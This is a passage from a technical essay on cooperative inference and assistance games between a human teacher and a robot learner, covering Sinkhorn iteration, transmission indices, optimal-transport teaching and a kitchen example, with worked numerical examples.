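The three aims can lead the same person to three different actions. Suppose orange and purple tiles may each be safe or dangerous, and the robot gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Both colours are in fact safe. The human can reach her goal on white tiles, cross an orange tile with one extra step, or cross an orange and a purple tile with two extra steps. Each extra step loses her 1 point, and the penalty for a dangerous tile is so large that nobody knowingly steps on one. The robot is literal and expects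 the human to choose Boltzmann-rationally among the open routes, with β = 1. The robot will later make its own trip, where a short cut over orange tiles saves 5 points, and it will take the short cut only if it is certain that orange is safe.

| Her route | Her cost | Robot's belief in the truth | Robot saves | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white only | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 0.48 | 5 | 4 |
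| orange and purple | 2 | 1.00 | 5 | 3 |

The white route lowers the robot's belief from 0.25 to 0.20, because a human for whom orange is dangerous always takes that route. A teacher who cares only about the robot's belief does best to cross both colours, which she does about 60% of the time under the power rule with α = 1. The best choice for the team is to cross orange alone, because the robot will meet no purple tiles and teaching it about purple loses a point with no benefit.

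The human who receives a bonus for belief does best to stay on white when κ = 1 and to cross both colours when κ = 4. Her best choice switches at about κ = 2.5. The orange route is not her best choice at any κ, because the first extra step raises belief by 0.28 and the second raises it by 0.52. Whenever the first increase is worth a point to her, the second is worth more.

The team's best route also depends on the robot's later trip. If that trip had a second short cut over purple tiles that saved another 5 points, crossing both colours would be best, with a total of 8. If it had no coloured tiles, the human should stay on white. A human with a fixed κ takes the same route in all three cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' shortcut has this limitation too, since η is a fixed penalty for leaving the robot with misleading feature totals.

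It is hard to tell from the experiments whether people aim to give a listener accurate beliefs or to help the listener act well. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues found that standard reference tasks conflate the two aims, because a listener who believes more strongly in the right object is also more likely to pick it. They propose "signaling bandits", games in which every object has some value, so a speaker can help a listener without giving them the most accurate beliefs.

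The payments in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment are closer to an assistance game than to the model that the data helped to build. Demonstrators kept the points from their own path, and their bonus also included the points their partner later won on a different grid, but they were not paid for what the partner believed. Their detours could come from a wish to inform or from a calculation about the partner's winnings. That calculation was hard because demonstrators did not know which tiles the partner would face on the other grid. A demonstrator in that position could reasonably aim to give the partner an accurate belief about every colour, so a fixed κ may describe her well even if she wants only the bonus.

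## Where does the mutual reasoning of teacher and learner settle?

If a teacher picks her evidence for a literal learner, but the learner knows that she is teaching, she has picked it for the wrong kind of learner. She can pick new evidence for a learner who expects teaching, but he can anticipate that as well, and then the new evidence is also meant for the wrong kind of learner. The example of the three cells on a line stopped after one round of this reasoning, but nothing in it gives a reason to stop there.

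In cooperative inference, we look for a teacher's rule and a learner's rule that another round of reasoning would leave unchanged. Such a pair is a fixed point, so we don't have to decide who reasons last.

### The two equations

Yang and colleagues write the pair like this, for hypotheses h and data d:

P_L(h | d) = P_T(d | h) P_L0(h) / P_L(d)

P_T(d | h) = P_L(h | d) P_T0(d) / P_T(h)

The subscripts L and T stand for the learner and the teacher. The learner's prior, P_L0(h), is his belief in h before the lesson. The teacher's prior, P_T0(d), is how readily she would pick d before considering what the learner will infer from it. The denominators make the probabilities add up to 1. P_L(d) is the sum of P_T(d | h) P_L0(h) over all hypotheses, and P_T(h) is the sum of P_L(h | d) P_T0(d) over all data.

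The first equation is Bayes' rule. The second is Shafto and colleagues' rule for the teacher, with the exponent α set to 1 and a prior over data added.

The teacher's and learner's equations operate on a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each piece of data. If both priors are uniform, they cancel out because they multiply every entry by the same number. The learner's equation then divides each column by its total, and the teacher's equation divides each row by its total. Alternating these two steps repeatedly is called Sinkhorn iteration, after the mathematician Richard Sinkhorn.

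### The walker and the lawn, continued

The example of the walker who may or may not be allowed on the grass produces a table small enough to follow by hand. The human is the teacher and the robot is the learner, which initially assigns a 50% probability to a ban. Round 0 is the literal reading. In each later round, the human responds to the robot's beliefs from the previous round, and the robot then updates how it interprets her.

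| Round | Grass is | Human takes grass | Human takes pavement | Robot's belief after grass | Robot's belief after pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allowed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | forbidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | allowed | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 | forbidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 |
| 2 | allowed | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 2 | forbidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 |

The human's probabilities add up to 1 along each row, and the robot's beliefs add up to 1 down each pair of rows. In round 1, the human responds to the robot's beliefs from round 0. If she may use the grass, crossing the lawn would make the robot certain that the grass is allowed, while keeping to the pavement would leave it with a belief of only 1/3 that it is. She chooses between them in the proportion 1 to 1/3, so she crosses with probability 3/4 and keeps to the pavement with probability 1/4. A human who may not use the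 grass keeps to the pavement with probability 1. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, its belief in a ban therefore rises to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

The robot's belief in a ban keeps rising with each round of reasoning, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Let x be the probability that a human who may use the grass takes the pavement, and y the robot's belief that the grass is allowed after it sees her on the pavement. The robot's step gives y = x/(1 + x), and the human's next step gives a new x equal to y/(1 + y). Both steps apply the same operation, which adds 1 to the reciprocal, so 1/y = 1/x + 1. Starting from x = 1/2, the reciprocals run 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. After n rounds, x is 1/(2n + 2) and the robot's belief in a ban is (2n + 2)/(2n + 3).

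The robot approaches certainty slowly. It needs 49 rounds of mutual reasoning to become 99% sure and 499 to become 99.9% sure, so each tenfold cut in its doubt takes about ten times as many rounds. The first round makes the robot 4/5 sure, as sure as the literal robot was after a second walk on the pavement. The second round makes it 6/7 sure, which is less than the 8/9 the literal robot reached after a third walk.

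Yang and colleagues work through the same pattern of zeros from a different starting point. Their learner first treats a walk on the pavement as equally compatible with both hypotheses, so his belief in a ban instead goes 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, and approaches the same limit.

### Why an unused option is evidence

The robot learns that the grass is off limits when the human does not cross it. A human who is allowed on the grass can show this by crossing it, which nobody under a ban would do, while a human under a ban can only take the pavement. As humans who are allowed on the grass start crossing it to inform the robot, walking on the pavement becomes evidence of a ban. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2019) describes similar reasoning by a learner, who concludes that the teacher meant one hypothesis because she would have picked different data to teach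 the other.

This inference depends on both players knowing that the lawn was available. If the walker had not noticed it, or thought it too muddy to cross, the robot could infer much less from her keeping to the pavement.

### When the iteration converges, and to what

For square tables, Sinkhorn and Knopp (1967) proved in *Concerning nonnegative matrices and doubly stochastic matrices* that alternately rescaling the rows and columns converges to a table whose rows and columns all add up to 1 if and only if the starting table has a positive diagonal. A positive diagonal pairs every hypothesis with its own piece of data using only nonzero cells.

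The grass table has exactly one positive diagonal, which pairs "allowed" with the lawn and "forbidden" with the pavement. The cell for a human who may use the grass but takes the pavement is on no positive diagonal, because that diagonal would also need the cell for a banned human crossing the lawn, which is zero. Cells on no positive diagonal shrink to zero. Yang and colleagues prove convergence by following the product of the entries on a positive diagonal, which never falls and cannot exceed 1. In the grass example the product runs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on.

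These vanishing cells also slow the iteration. Wang (2026), in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis*, proved that the error after k steps shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by k. Earlier work had shown that it can shrink no faster than this when a cell that starts above zero has to vanish. If no cell has to vanish, each step removes a fixed share of the remaining error.

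The result is different when the human makes mistakes. Suppose again that she strays onto forbidden grass 27% of the time, so that no cell in the table is zero. After she walks on the pavement, mutual reasoning adds little to the robot's belief that the grass is forbidden, which rises from 0.594 to 0.621 in one round and settles at 0.622.

The teacher's equation includes only the robot's belief, so the penalty for walking on forbidden grass affects only the starting table. As a result, the human under a ban strays more often at the fixed point, 38% of the time instead of 27%.

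Most problems have different numbers of data and hypotheses, so their tables aren't square. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that with uniform priors the iteration converges for any rectangular table that has no empty row or column. The teacher and the learner then end with different tables, each a rescaling of the other.

Suppose the street has a pavement on each side, so the human can cross the lawn or take either pavement. A human who may use the grass starts by taking each route a third of the time, and one who may not takes each pavement half the time. At the fixed point, the first human crosses the lawn 2/3 of the time and takes each pavement 1/6 of the time. After seeing a walk on either pavement, the robot's belief in a ban is 3/4. With one pavement it was 1, although the second pavement gives the robot no new information. A uniform prior over the three routes gives the two pavements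 a combined weight of 2/3, so the fixed point depends on how the designer lists the options.

### Unequal priors

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to arbitrary priors. The iteration still rescales a table, but the rows must now add up to the learner's prior and the columns to the teacher's.

For the grass example this gives a simple rule. Let q be the robot's starting belief in a ban and w the human's prior for the pavement. At the fixed point, walks on the pavement make up a share w of all walks, averaged over both goals. Walks under a ban make up a share q, and they are all on the pavement. So after a walk on the pavement, the robot believes in a ban with probability q/w, as long as q is no larger than w. With two pavements, for instance, (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. If there is one pavement and w = 1/2, the belief after a single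 walk develops like this:

| Starting belief in a ban | Literal robot | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.462 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.957 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.998 | 1 |

A robot that starts out thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that the grass is banned gains almost nothing from mutual reasoning. Even after seeing the human walk on the pavement, it mostly believes that the grass is allowed, so a human who may use the grass has little need to cross the lawn. She still uses the pavement 4/9 of the time, so a walk there remains weak evidence of a ban. The certainty in the original example therefore depends as much on the even starting odds as on the mutual reasoning. Even odds are also the borderline case, where convergence is slow.

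When q is larger than w, the two priors conflict. If a ban has probability 0.6, for example, all of that probability has to go in the pavement column, which can hold only 0.5. Wang's 2026 paper uses this pattern as its example of a rescaling problem with no solution. *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution* (2022) shows that the iteration then approaches two separate tables, one after the row steps and one after the column steps. This does no harm in the grass example, because in both tables only people under a ban are on the pavement, so the robot becomes certain about the ban.

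### How many rounds people use

The fixed point describes players who have finished reasoning, but a person who stops after one or two rounds behaves differently. Of the models that Wang, Wang and colleagues compare, only those of Shafto and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues run to the fixed point. The others, including the rational speech act models and Fisac and colleagues' model of value alignment, stop after one or two rounds.

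Some of the evidence on people comes from studies of strategic games. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes a model that Camerer and colleagues fitted to a large body of human play in 2004. In the model, each player assumes that everyone else reasons less deeply, and the number of reasoning steps per player follows a Poisson distribution. The fitted average was 1.5 steps, which implies that about 22% of players do not reason about others at all, 33% take one step, 25% take two and 19% take more. The survey also reports that artificial agents gained little from reasoning more than two levels deep in repeated rock-paper-scissors and sequential negotiation. Players in such games do not necessarily share a reward, so the figures may not carry over to teaching.

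Reference games are closer to teaching, because speaker and listener want the same outcome. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games* (2023) cites earlier findings that people rarely use more than one or two levels of recursion in signalling games. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) compared different depths of recursion on data from an online game that Vogel and colleagues ran in 2014. In such a game, the speaker has one word to identify one of three faces: one with only a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. The listener hears "glasses", which fits two of them.

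A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives the two faces with glasses even odds. But a speaker who meant the one with the hat could have said "hat", which fits no other face, while a speaker who meant the one with the moustache had no unambiguous word, because "moustache" also fits another face. With α = 1 and equal priors, the listener's belief in the face with glasses and a moustache rises to 60% after one round and 69% after two, and approaches its fixed point of 100% with further rounds.

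Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the model matched people's choices better over the first few rounds of reasoning, then worse. The standard model fitted best after one round with α = 0.9, when its predictions correlated at 0.98 with people's choices. A variant in which speakers also favour frequent words fitted about as well, with a correlation of 0.97, but at α = 1.2 and after five rounds. These results are evidence against people reasoning all the way to the fixed point, but the number of rounds they seem to use depends on the model fitted.

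Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the fixed point sometimes describes people better than one round of reasoning does. Suppose "two of the apples are red" literally means that at least two are. With uniform priors, listeners at the fixed point take it to mean exactly two, as people usually do, and always understand the speaker. After one round, they understand her only half the time. But this comparison holds α at 1. If the speaker nearly always picks the best word, one round is also enough for "two" to mean exactly two, so this reading is weak evidence that people reason for many rounds. For "some", which people take to mean "not all", both the one-round model and the fixed point gave the right reading.

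People may also differ in how deeply they reason about each other. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats this depth as a hidden quantity, infers it from each person's behaviour, and applies the method to human reference games with colours.

A robot that assumes the wrong depth of human reasoning can be badly overconfident. In the grass example with even odds of a ban, a human who reasons for one round and is allowed on the lawn still takes the pavement a quarter of the time. A robot that expects the human to follow the fixed-point strategy treats every walk on the pavement as proof of a ban, and it is wrong about one in five of those walks.

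## How good and how stable is the point where it settles?

At a fixed point, the teacher's and learner's rules fit each other, but the definition does not require the learner to understand the teacher well. So Yang and colleagues defined a score for understanding.

### The Transmission Index and the Cooperative Index

Yang and colleagues define the Transmission Index as

TI = (1/N) Σ_h Σ_d P_T(d | h) P_L(h | d),

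where N is the number of hypotheses. For each hypothesis, take every piece of data the teacher might choose, multiply the probability that she chooses it by the belief it gives the learner in the right hypothesis, and add up the results. Then average over the hypotheses. The index is 1 if the learner always becomes certain of the truth, 0 if he always becomes certain of something false, and 1/N if the data tell him nothing.

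In the grass example the index goes like this:

| Round | If the grass is allowed | If it is forbidden | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 | 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 4/5 | 1 × 4/5 = 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/7 = 6/7 | 1 × 6/7 = 6/7 | 6/7 |

The Cooperative Index is the Transmission Index at the fixed point. Here it is 1.

The Cooperative Index counts every hypothesis equally, however unlikely it is. If the robot initially gives a ban a one-in-ten chance, the index is 0.56, because the robot nearly always misreads a human who is under a ban. If the hypotheses are instead weighted by the robot's starting odds, its average belief in the truth is 0.84. The index also leaves out any reward the team loses when the human acts to teach the robot. In the earlier example with coloured tiles, the index would be highest for the human who crossed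 both colours, although crossing orange alone earned the team more.

### When communication can be perfect

Yang and colleagues proved that, for a square starting table with uniform priors and at least one positive diagonal, the Cooperative Index is 1 exactly when the table has only one positive diagonal. This is equivalent to being able to reorder the rows and columns so that every cell on the main diagonal is positive and every cell below it is zero. A table that can be reordered this way is called triangular.

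The first two statements are equivalent because the iteration drives every cell that is not on a positive diagonal to zero. If there is only one positive diagonal, each hypothesis ends up with one piece of data that no other hypothesis uses, whereas a second diagonal leaves at least one piece of data ambiguous.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows why a triangular table works. A learner has to find a threshold, which is 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. Suppose the teacher has only three lessons, each with two labelled numbers:

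| Threshold | 0 negative, 1 positive | 0 negative, 2 positive | 0 negative, 3 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fits | fits | fits |
| 2 | no | fits | fits |
| 3 | no | no | fits |

A literal learner splits his belief evenly among the thresholds that fit the lesson. Even if the teacher always picks the best lesson for him, his belief in the true threshold is 1, 1/2 or 1/3 when that threshold is 1, 2 or 3, an average of 0.611. The ambiguity disappears when the teacher and learner reason about each other. A teacher who means 3 can only use the last lesson, so the learner reads that lesson as 3. A teacher who means 2 must then use the middle lesson, so the first lesson means 1.

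The ambiguity remains if there is no such starting point. Suppose three hypotheses form a ring, where each fits two pieces of data and each piece of data fits two hypotheses. The resulting table has two positive diagonals. If all the filled cells are equal, every belief stays at 1/2 and so does the index. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that a square table with d positive diagonals has an index of at least 1/d, so the ring has the lowest index possible for two diagonals.

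The zeros matter most for robots because a Boltzmann-rational human never produces any, which keeps the index below 1 when there are two or more goals. In the grass example, the index depends on the product of β and the penalty for straying. When the product is 1, the index is 0.53, barely better than the 0.50 of a robot that learns nothing. The index rises to 0.86 when the product is 5 and 0.99 when it is 10.

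Yang and colleagues found the same in a curve-fitting problem, where the learner had to tell a straight line from a parabola. Perfect communication was possible at every signal strength only if the learner's model ruled out errors beyond a certain size. It was not possible with normally distributed errors, which can be of any size.

The theorem has a counterpart in learning theory. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the size of the smallest set of examples that rules out every other hypothesis, or infinity if no set does. One walk across the lawn proves to a literal robot that the grass is allowed, but no number of walks on the pavement proves that it is banned, so the average teaching dimension is infinite. The average stays infinite at every round before the fixed point, because the robot still has a little doubt. At the fixed point, a single walk on the pavement proves a ban, and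 the average falls to 1. Yang and colleagues also define an expected teaching dimension, which averages the size of lessons weighted by how well they work, and so stays finite when lessons succeed only some of the time.

### What iteration cannot change

For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the cross-ratio is ad/(bc). Multiplying a row or column by any number changes the top and bottom by the same factor, so Sinkhorn iteration, which only multiplies rows and columns, never changes the cross-ratio. For larger square tables, the corresponding ratio is the product of the entries along one positive diagonal divided by the product along another. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that two such tables with at least one positive diagonal lead to the same fixed point if and only if these ratios agree.

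Take a human with two possible goals and two possible actions:

| | first action | second action |
|---|---|---|
| first goal | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| second goal | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row and column already adds up to 1, so the table is a fixed point. However many rounds the players go through, the robot stays 60% sure after seeing the first action, and the index stays at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The players could do better. If both actions carried the same penalty, the human could always take the first action for the first goal and the second for the second, and a robot that expected this would always be right. Cooperative inference doesn't find this solution because its teacher chooses evidence in proportion to the learner's belief instead of always choosing the best evidence. So a fixed point of cooperative inference need not be a pair of best responses.

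### Squaring the beliefs

The teacher can sharpen the table if she favours good evidence more strongly. Suppose she squares the learner's beliefs in every round before rescaling them, which is Shafto and colleagues' rule with α = 2. The robot starts with a belief of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Squaring the belief squares the odds:

| Round | Odds | Robot's belief in the right goal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
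| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The robot's certainty comes from assuming that the human reliably picks the better evidence, as the exponent describes, and that she has reasoned through every round. The robot also has to know how reliable she is. If she still takes the first action only 60% of the time, the robot will be 96% sure after each action and wrong 40% of the time.

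Repeated squaring also magnifies differences too small for anyone to notice. A table that starts at 0.51 and 0.49 reaches 0.994 and 0.006 after seven rounds. If the human's table leans slightly one way and the robot's slightly the other, they settle on opposite readings and the index falls almost to 0. Without squaring, the same disagreement would leave the index at about 0.50.

### Teaching as transport

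Wang, Wang and colleagues put the exponent into a more general theory. They borrow from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began in 1781 with Gaspard Monge's question of how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In their version, the teacher moves probability from hypotheses to data. A plan P gives the probability of each pair of hypothesis and data, and its totals must match the two priors. The best plan minimises

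Σ C(d, h) P(d, h) − (1/λ) H(P).

The cost C(d, h) is −log of the learner's belief in h after seeing d, plus any cost of using d, so it is high for data that would leave the learner doubting the truth. H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which increases as the probability is spread more evenly. Because the plan's totals are fixed, an even spread means that the teacher's choice of data depends little on the hypothesis. So 1/λ acts as a penalty on choices that depend on the hypothesis, and the penalty is small for a teacher with a high λ.

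The solution is to raise each entry of the literal learner's table to the power λ once and then run Sinkhorn iteration. With λ = 2, the table of 0.6 and 0.4 moves to 0.69 and 0.31 and stays there. Three rounds of squaring correspond to λ = 2³ = 8, and further rounds would correspond to larger values.

In this framework, earlier models differ in both λ and the number of rounds. Yang and colleagues' model has λ = 1, as does Shafto and colleagues' model when α = 1. For other values of α, Shafto and colleagues apply the exponent in every round, which a single λ cannot reproduce. The rational speech act models use an exponent fitted to the data. Machine teaching, which designs the best training examples for a learning algorithm, takes one step and then always picks the best item. Fisac and colleagues' robot model also picks only the best action, and Wang, Wang and colleagues object that this can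 assign the same action to several goals.

In this framework, the players also do not have to agree on where the reasoning starts. A teacher who starts with a literal learner reaches the same fixed point as one who starts with a learner who has already reasoned for a round, because their tables have the same cross-ratios. This holds only if both continue until the reasoning converges.

### When the two starting tables differ

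So far the human and the robot have started from the same table. In practice, a robot has its own estimate of how people behave, and that estimate will be somewhat wrong.

Some errors do no harm. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that changing a cell that lies on no positive diagonal leaves the fixed point unchanged, provided the change creates no new positive diagonal. In the grass example, if the robot believed that a human who may use the grass takes the pavement 90% of the time instead of 50%, it would still end up certain of a ban after the human walks on the pavement.

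Errors in other cells do matter. A theorem that Sinkhorn proved in 1972 guarantees that a small difference in the starting tables leads to a small difference in the fixed point, but an error that fills an empty cell can have a larger effect because it creates a new diagonal. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto raised one entry by 0.5 in the ring of three hypotheses. No cell of the fixed point moved by more than 0.034 when the entry was already positive, while the largest change was 0.155 when it had been zero.

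The change can exceed any fixed multiple of the error. Suppose the human never walks on forbidden grass, but the robot thinks she does so 1% of the time. At the fixed point of its own table, the robot's belief in a ban after a walk on the pavement is 0.91 instead of 1, a change of nine times the error. With an error of 0.01%, the belief is 0.99, a change of about a hundred times the error.

A teacher with a large λ nearly always picks the best evidence, so she communicates best with a learner who shares her table, but disagreements between their tables do more harm. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' example, the teacher's table has one positive diagonal, and the product of its entries is 1. The learner's table differs in one cell, which is 0.1 instead of 0. That cell completes a second diagonal, whose product is 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, so the learner leans towards the wrong pairing. The index is 0.41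 at λ = 1 and 0.32 at λ = 2 (the paper prints 0.25, which is the value at λ = 3), and it goes to 0 as λ grows.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested random tables, a million for each setting. In one test, they changed 3% of the entries in one player's 100-by-100 table. Players who iterated to the fixed point lost less understanding than players who stopped after one step, and their advantage grew with the size of the change. Both players reasoned to the same depth in each comparison, so the simulations are no evidence that a robot should run to the fixed point when its user stops after one round.

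If the players discover that their tables differ, they can estimate the corrected plan without starting again. They use a formula, derived by Wang, Wang and colleagues, for how the fixed point changes with each entry. In simulations, the estimate worked very well for changed entries but only modestly for changed priors.

### Several lessons in a row

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) extends the method to a series of lessons. Before each lesson, both players rescale the shared table so that each piece of data has the same total and each hypothesis has a total proportional to the learner's current belief in it. The teacher then draws a piece of data at random, with probabilities proportional to the true hypothesis's entries in the table. The learner takes the entries for that piece of data as his new belief. The teacher can do the same calculation, so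 she always knows what he believes.

This method is provably consistent, meaning that the learner's belief converges to the truth over the lessons. The proof requires a table with no zeros, at least as many pieces of data as hypotheses, no two hypotheses with proportional entries, and a learner who does not rule out the truth at the start. So even a human who makes mistakes can eventually teach the robot her goal. Ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the teacher draws from the same fixed probabilities every time, is also consistent, so the question is which method converges faster.

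Their worked example has two hypotheses and two pieces of data. The first piece appears 75% of the time under the true hypothesis and 50% of the time under the other. The learner starts with even odds:

| | Ordinary Bayes | Sequential cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the truth after seeing the first piece once | 0.600 | 0.634 |
| After seeing it twice | 0.692 | 0.758 |
| Average belief in the truth after one lesson | 0.533 | 0.536 |
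| Average after two lessons | 0.563 | 0.566 |

Wang, Wang and Shafto report the top two rows, where both learners see the same data. This overstates the cooperative method's advantage, because the cooperative teacher picks the more convincing piece of data less often, 63% of the time in the first lesson instead of 75%. The bottom two rows average over what each teacher would pick, and there the advantage nearly disappears.

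The advantage is larger in the long run. By their formulas, the learner's log-odds on the truth in this example grow by 0.131 per lesson with ordinary Bayes and 0.144 with the cooperative method, so reaching 99% certainty takes about 35 lessons with ordinary Bayes and 32 with the cooperative method.

Wang, Wang and Shafto compared these rates on randomly drawn tables. With two hypotheses, the cooperative method is faster on a larger share of tables when the teacher has more pieces of data to choose from. A formula fitted to their simulations gives a share of 68% for two pieces, 86% for ten and 99.9% for fifty. For square tables with more than 17 hypotheses, the cooperative method was faster on every one of 100 million tables. It also did better in the short run. On 20-by-20 tables, the average belief in the truth was higher and varied less after both 5 and 30 lessons.

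The table of 0.6 and 0.4 is one of the exceptions. Its rate is 0.081 with ordinary Bayes and 0.080 with the cooperative method, so with either method the robot needs about 57 lessons to become 99% sure. The gain is also small in Wang, Wang and Shafto's one example with movement. A teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid, and the possible goals are in the two top corners. Going left or up brings her equally close to the left-hand goal, but going left also shows the learner which goal she wants. If a reward one step further away is worth 10% less, she goes left 36% of the time under ordinary Bayes and 37% under the cooperative method.

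The cooperative method is more fragile than ordinary Bayes when the players' priors differ. An ordinary Bayesian learner reaches the truth from any prior that gives it some weight. In the cooperative method, the teacher adapts her lessons to what she thinks the learner believes. Once she thinks he is nearly certain of the truth, she picks every piece of data about equally often, and on average such lessons no longer move him towards it. If he is only 80% sure of the truth when this happens, he still becomes certain of one hypothesis, but about one time in five it is false.

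Based on simulations with three and four hypotheses, Wang, Wang and Shafto conjecture, but have not proved, a limit on how often the learner ends up wrong. The limit is the difference between the learner's prior and the teacher's estimate of it, divided by the probability that her estimate gives the truth. If she thinks the learner gives the truth a probability of 1/3 and the priors differ by 0.05, the limit would be 15%. The teacher in their model never checks what the learner believes, while a human working beside a robot could notice from its actions that it has misunderstood her.

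## How does the equilibrium work when human and robot act together over many steps?

In cooperative inference, the teacher chooses data and the learner only forms beliefs. In an assistance game, the robot also acts, and its actions change the human's remaining options. When she decides whether to teach, she has to consider how the robot will use the lesson for the rest of the task. The robot has to take this into account when it interprets each of her actions. Fisac and colleagues expressed the problem in four equations and solved them for a small kitchen task.

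### One planner for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already turned the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. On every turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which lists one action for each possible goal. The human takes the action listed for her own goal. The coordinator sees her action and updates its belief about θ.

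This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. The only hidden part is θ, so a kitchen with 18 arrangements of food and 4 possible recipes becomes a POMDP with 72 states. Problems in which both players have private information are much harder, because the planner must also track what each player has seen.

The coordinator also prevents an endless regress, in which the robot has a belief about the goal, the human has a belief about that belief, and so on. But the solution requires both players to be rational and to agree on their policies before the game starts. Fisac and colleagues considered this unrealistic for people, so they looked for an equivalent result with a human who makes mistakes.

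### The four equations

Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward the team can expect if the state is s, the robot's belief is b, the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and the human's goal is θ. On each turn the human sees the robot's action before she chooses hers. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, applied to the team's value:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

The literal human's values do not depend on b, but these do, so she takes into account what the robot currently believes and what it will believe after she acts. The robot uses the same probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

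b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ).

The robot makes no mistakes, but it does not know θ. It therefore averages the team's value over the possible goals and over the choices the human might make under each, and takes the action with the highest average:

πᴿ(s, b) = the aᴿ that maximises Σ Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ),

where the sum runs over aᴴ and θ. This average includes what the robot will learn later, so the robot may choose an action because the human's reply to it will be informative.

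The last equation is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now as the reward now plus the value of what follows:

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[ Q′(s′, b′, a′ᴴ, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ) ].

Here Q′ is the value on the next turn, s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and a′ᴴ is the human's next action. The expectation E averages over the possible next states and human actions.

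As in any assistance game, the human cares about the robot's belief b′ only because it determines what the robot does next.

She does need to know b, which she cannot see. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise that β describes. That noise covers random misjudgements but not consistent ones, such as always assuming that the robot has understood her.

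### One fixed point per turn

The equations are circular. The value of a human action depends on what the robot believes after seeing it. That belief depends on how likely the human was to take the action under each goal, which in turn depends on the action's value. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating beliefs is fixed before planning starts, but here it changes with the values the planner is computing.

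Fisac and colleagues solve the equations backwards from the end of the task. On the last turn no later belief matters, so Q equals the reward and the human's choice probabilities follow from it. On the turn before, the planner has already computed the value of each possible belief, so it only has to find choice probabilities for the human and an interpretation by the robot that are consistent with each other on that turn. It stores the resulting values and goes back another turn, so it never has to solve the mutual reasoning for the whole task at once.

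### Soup or salad

In ChefWorld, Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, a human and a robot cook with three ingredients. Spinach can be absent or chopped, tomatoes absent, chopped or puréed, and bread absent, sliced or toasted. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The team scores only if it makes the dish the human wants, but she cannot or will not tell the robot which one.

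A simplified ending of this game can be solved by hand. The tomatoes are chopped, the bread is toasted and there is no spinach yet. The human has one move and can either add spinach or wait. If she adds spinach, the salad is finished and soup is impossible. If she waits, the robot makes the last move, either puréeing the tomatoes to finish a soup or adding spinach to finish a salad. The dish she wants is worth 1. The robot starts out 80% sure that she wants salad, and β = 5.

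On the last move, the robot makes the dish it thinks the human is more likely to want. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal. Under that assumption, a human who wants salad gets it whether she adds the spinach or leaves it to the robot, so she waits half the time. A human who wants soup waits 99.3% of the time. After seeing her wait, the robot weights soup at 0.2 × 0.993 = 0.199 and salad at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Its belief in soup rises only from 20% to 33%, so it adds spinach. A human who wants soup can't prevent this, since adding spinach herself would also ruin the soup.

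Now suppose that the robot purées the tomatoes whenever she waits. A human who wants salad then has to add the spinach herself:

| She wants | Adds spinach | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| salad | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| soup | 0.007 | 0.993 |

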